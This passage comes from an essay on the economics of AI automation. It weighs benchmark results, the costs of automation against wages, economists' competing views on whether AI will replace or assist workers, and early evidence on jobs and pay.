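The share of work that AI can do is the least certain number in the calculation, though researchers have tried to measure it. For *GDPval* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to supply tasks from their own work. The tasks included legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing plans. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 that December.

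The Remote Labor Index gave a very different result in October 2025. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, such as animated videos, architectural plans and video games. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost about $630. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best system, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

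Much of the difference comes from what the tests include. A GDPval task has clear instructions and the necessary files, and the model produces one document. The freelance projects were longer, and many required several kinds of files that had to fit together, so one broken file or missing scene could make the whole delivery useless. Employers pay for both kinds of work, but when an employee receives a task as clearly defined as those in GDPval, someone else has usually done the work of defining it.

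Both scores are from 2025, before the progress on software tasks that surprised Cotra. The 2.5% is useful mainly as a baseline, and as evidence that a model that matches experts on separate tasks can still fail at nearly all complete projects.

Neither test covers physical work, which a large part of the world's labour force does. Automating construction, cleaning, farming and nursing requires robots as well as software, and robots have their own break-even price. The high case in the table, in which AI does half of all paid work, is therefore much harder to reach than a test of office tasks suggests.

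### What AI costs compared with a worker

The break-even formula near the start counts hardware and electricity, but an employer also has to pay somebody to adapt the AI to a particular workplace. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* shows how much this can matter. It summarises *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues.

Its example is a small bakery where five bakers each cost $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of food. A camera system that did all the checking would save

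*5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year*

which is far less than the system would cost. Suppose the system costs $100,000 a year, whatever the size of the bakery. Each baker's checking is worth $2,880, so the owner needs at least 35 bakers to break even. Brookings calls this the minimum viable scale.

The researchers identified 414 tasks in the American economy that computer vision could do. They asked people who did those tasks how accurate a system would have to be, then estimated the cost of building one for each firm. Automation would have been cheaper than paying workers for tasks that accounted for 23% of the wages paid for all 414. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could have profitably automated less than a tenth of its vision work.

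Cheaper systems would increase automation only slowly, because many tasks involve few people or low wages. Brookings found that some tasks would not be worth automating even if a system cost $1,000, while others could justify $100 million. Costs would have to keep falling by large multiples for automation to increase steadily. This seriously complicates the hardware argument, in which a machine undercuts "the worker" at a single price.

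But the same study found that automation would be worthwhile for 88% of the pay if one supplier could serve a whole industry and charge competitive prices. General-purpose models come close to this, since a single model can serve a bakery, a law firm and a software company, and instructions in plain English replace much of the costly adaptation. The 23% figure therefore describes custom vision systems at the start of the 2020s well, but it is probably too low for office work in 2026.

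Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, said in April 2026 that "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees" on his team. Fortune ran this under a headline saying that AI costs more than paying human workers, but the quotation does not support that. A team that develops AI spends heavily on computers for training and experiments, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, so its costs are weak evidence of what an insurance company would pay to have AI process a claim.

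Uber's chief technology officer said its engineers' use of AI coding tools had "blown away" the budget he had thought he would need. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations had cut back on such tools because of the cost. These reports show that the bills are large, but neither establishes what the work was worth. Engineers may have used the tools so much because they were valuable.

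AI prices could rise or fall. Keith Lee, a finance professor interviewed by Rogelberg, said that flat subscriptions were failing to cover the cost of serving heavy users. One firm found that fees for AI software had risen by 20% to 37% in a year. But Gartner expected the cost of running a very large model to fall by more than 90% in four years, or about 44% a year.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that the cost of serving customers is not the main obstacle. The company spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue at the start of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, when it made its first operating profit in the six quarters shown. In its November filing, it reported an operating loss for the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

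For many office tasks, checking the AI's work costs more than running it. Suppose an employer lets AI try a task first, has a person check the result, and gives the task to a worker if the AI has failed. The expected cost is

*a + c + (1 − p) × w*

where *a* is the cost of the attempt, *c* the cost of checking, *p* the chance of success and *w* what the worker costs. Using the AI saves money only if *a + c* is less than *p × w*. In an invented case, the attempt costs $2, checking costs $50 and the worker costs $200:

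- With a 70% chance of success, the expected cost is $112, and the employer saves $88.
- With a 2.5% chance, it is $247, and the employer would do better not to try.
- The employer breaks even at a 26% chance of success.

Halving the cost of computing would save only $1 in the first case, while halving the cost of checking would save $25. Once brain-scale hardware is cheap, better and more predictable software may therefore matter much more to customers than cheaper chips. This strengthens the incentive to improve the software, as the premise requires, but doesn't make the improvements easier to find.

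### Replacing workers or assisting them

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks the incentive to replace workers is too strong. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argued that engineers, managers and governments all favour AI that imitates people over AI that helps them do new things. Human performance gives engineers an obvious target. Managers often find it easier to see how to remove a worker from a process than how to redesign it. American tax law also encourages replacement by taxing wages more heavily than investment in machines. If AI replaces workers, they lose bargaining power because employers no longer need them.

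He also argued that replacing labour creates less wealth than making new things possible. He imagined the mythical inventor Daedalus building machines that did every job in ancient Greece. Nobody would have had to work, but people would still have had no antibiotics, aeroplanes or telephones, because most of the value created since then has come from doing things the Greeks could not do. If he is right, the wage bill understates what AI could be worth, and companies that focus on it may miss larger gains. His argument still supports the incentive premise, since he expects people to build substitutes for labour even when something else would be better.

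Daron Acemoglu doubts that there is much money to save. He and Pascual Restrepo have described some earlier inventions as "so-so" automation, such as self-service checkouts, which replace workers but barely reduce costs. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated AI's effect on productivity over ten years by multiplying three numbers:

*share of tasks affected × saving in labour costs × labour's share of all costs*

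He started with estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. Using the 23% from the computer vision study, he calculated that 4.6% of all tasks would be profitable to automate within ten years. Experiments with AI assistants suggested average savings of 27% in labour costs, and labour makes up a little over half of all costs. This gives a gain of about 0.66% over the decade, which would hardly justify the present spending.

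The method is sensible, but the inputs now look too low. Replacing 23% with the 88% that Brookings gives for industry-wide suppliers raises the gain to 2.5%. The 27% comes from experiments in which AI helped people who stayed in their jobs. If AI did the same tasks alone at a tenth of the wage, the saving would be 90% and the gain more than 8%. The gain would be larger still if AI could affect more than a fifth of tasks, which seems likely because the models have improved so much since researchers made that estimate. Acemoglu was forecasting the effects of AI roughly as it stood in 2024, so his figure is a poor guide to the value of human-level AI.

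Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, expect AI to replace human labour completely. They argued in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that AI which only assists people is a temporary stage. A company that keeps a person in the process is limited by that person's speed and has to pay their wage, so they expect competitors that remove the person to undercut it eventually. On this view, tools like Claude Code are a step towards full automation, whatever their makers intend.

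This is plausible for work that customers judge only by its result, such as processing invoices. It is less convincing where customers want a person, as they may with a teacher or a priest, or where the law requires someone to take responsibility. The argument also depends on AI becoming good enough to work unsupervised. Until then, competition favours the companies that combine people and AI most effectively, and a company that removes the people too early will lose business.

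Erdil and Barnett disagree with the plan that Mowshowitz attributes to Anthropic. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they pointed out that research accounts for a small part of economic growth, and that a system able to do everything a researcher does could probably do most other jobs too. They therefore expected companies to earn most of their money from ordinary work across the economy. OpenAI is closer to Anthropic's view and expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic supports the companies' view on timing, since AI is speeding up research well before it can do most other jobs, but it does not show where most of the revenue will eventually come from.

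### Jobs and pay so far

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen searched American payroll data for signs that AI was already replacing workers on a large scale. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations after late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, and pay changed very little.

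This is the best evidence of replacement, but other events may explain some of it. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The study adjusted for shocks that affected a whole firm, but this only partly solves the problem, because a firm short of money may stop hiring beginners first.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about as much and worked about as many hours as similar workers elsewhere, and the data ruled out average effects of more than 1% or 2%. The study covers 2023 and 2024, when most people were using AI to write and answer questions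 and it could not yet carry out long tasks by itself.

By spring 2026, the Yale Budget Lab still saw no widespread sign of AI displacing jobs, according to Rogelberg. Technology layoffs were rising, with more than 92,000 by late April compared with about 120,000 in all of 2025. But companies that use AI can lay people off for reasons other than AI taking over their work. When Meta announced plans to dismiss about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, it wrote in a memo that this would help to "offset the other investments we're making". Meta was cutting its wage bill to help pay for AI, whether or not the AI could yet do those people's jobs.
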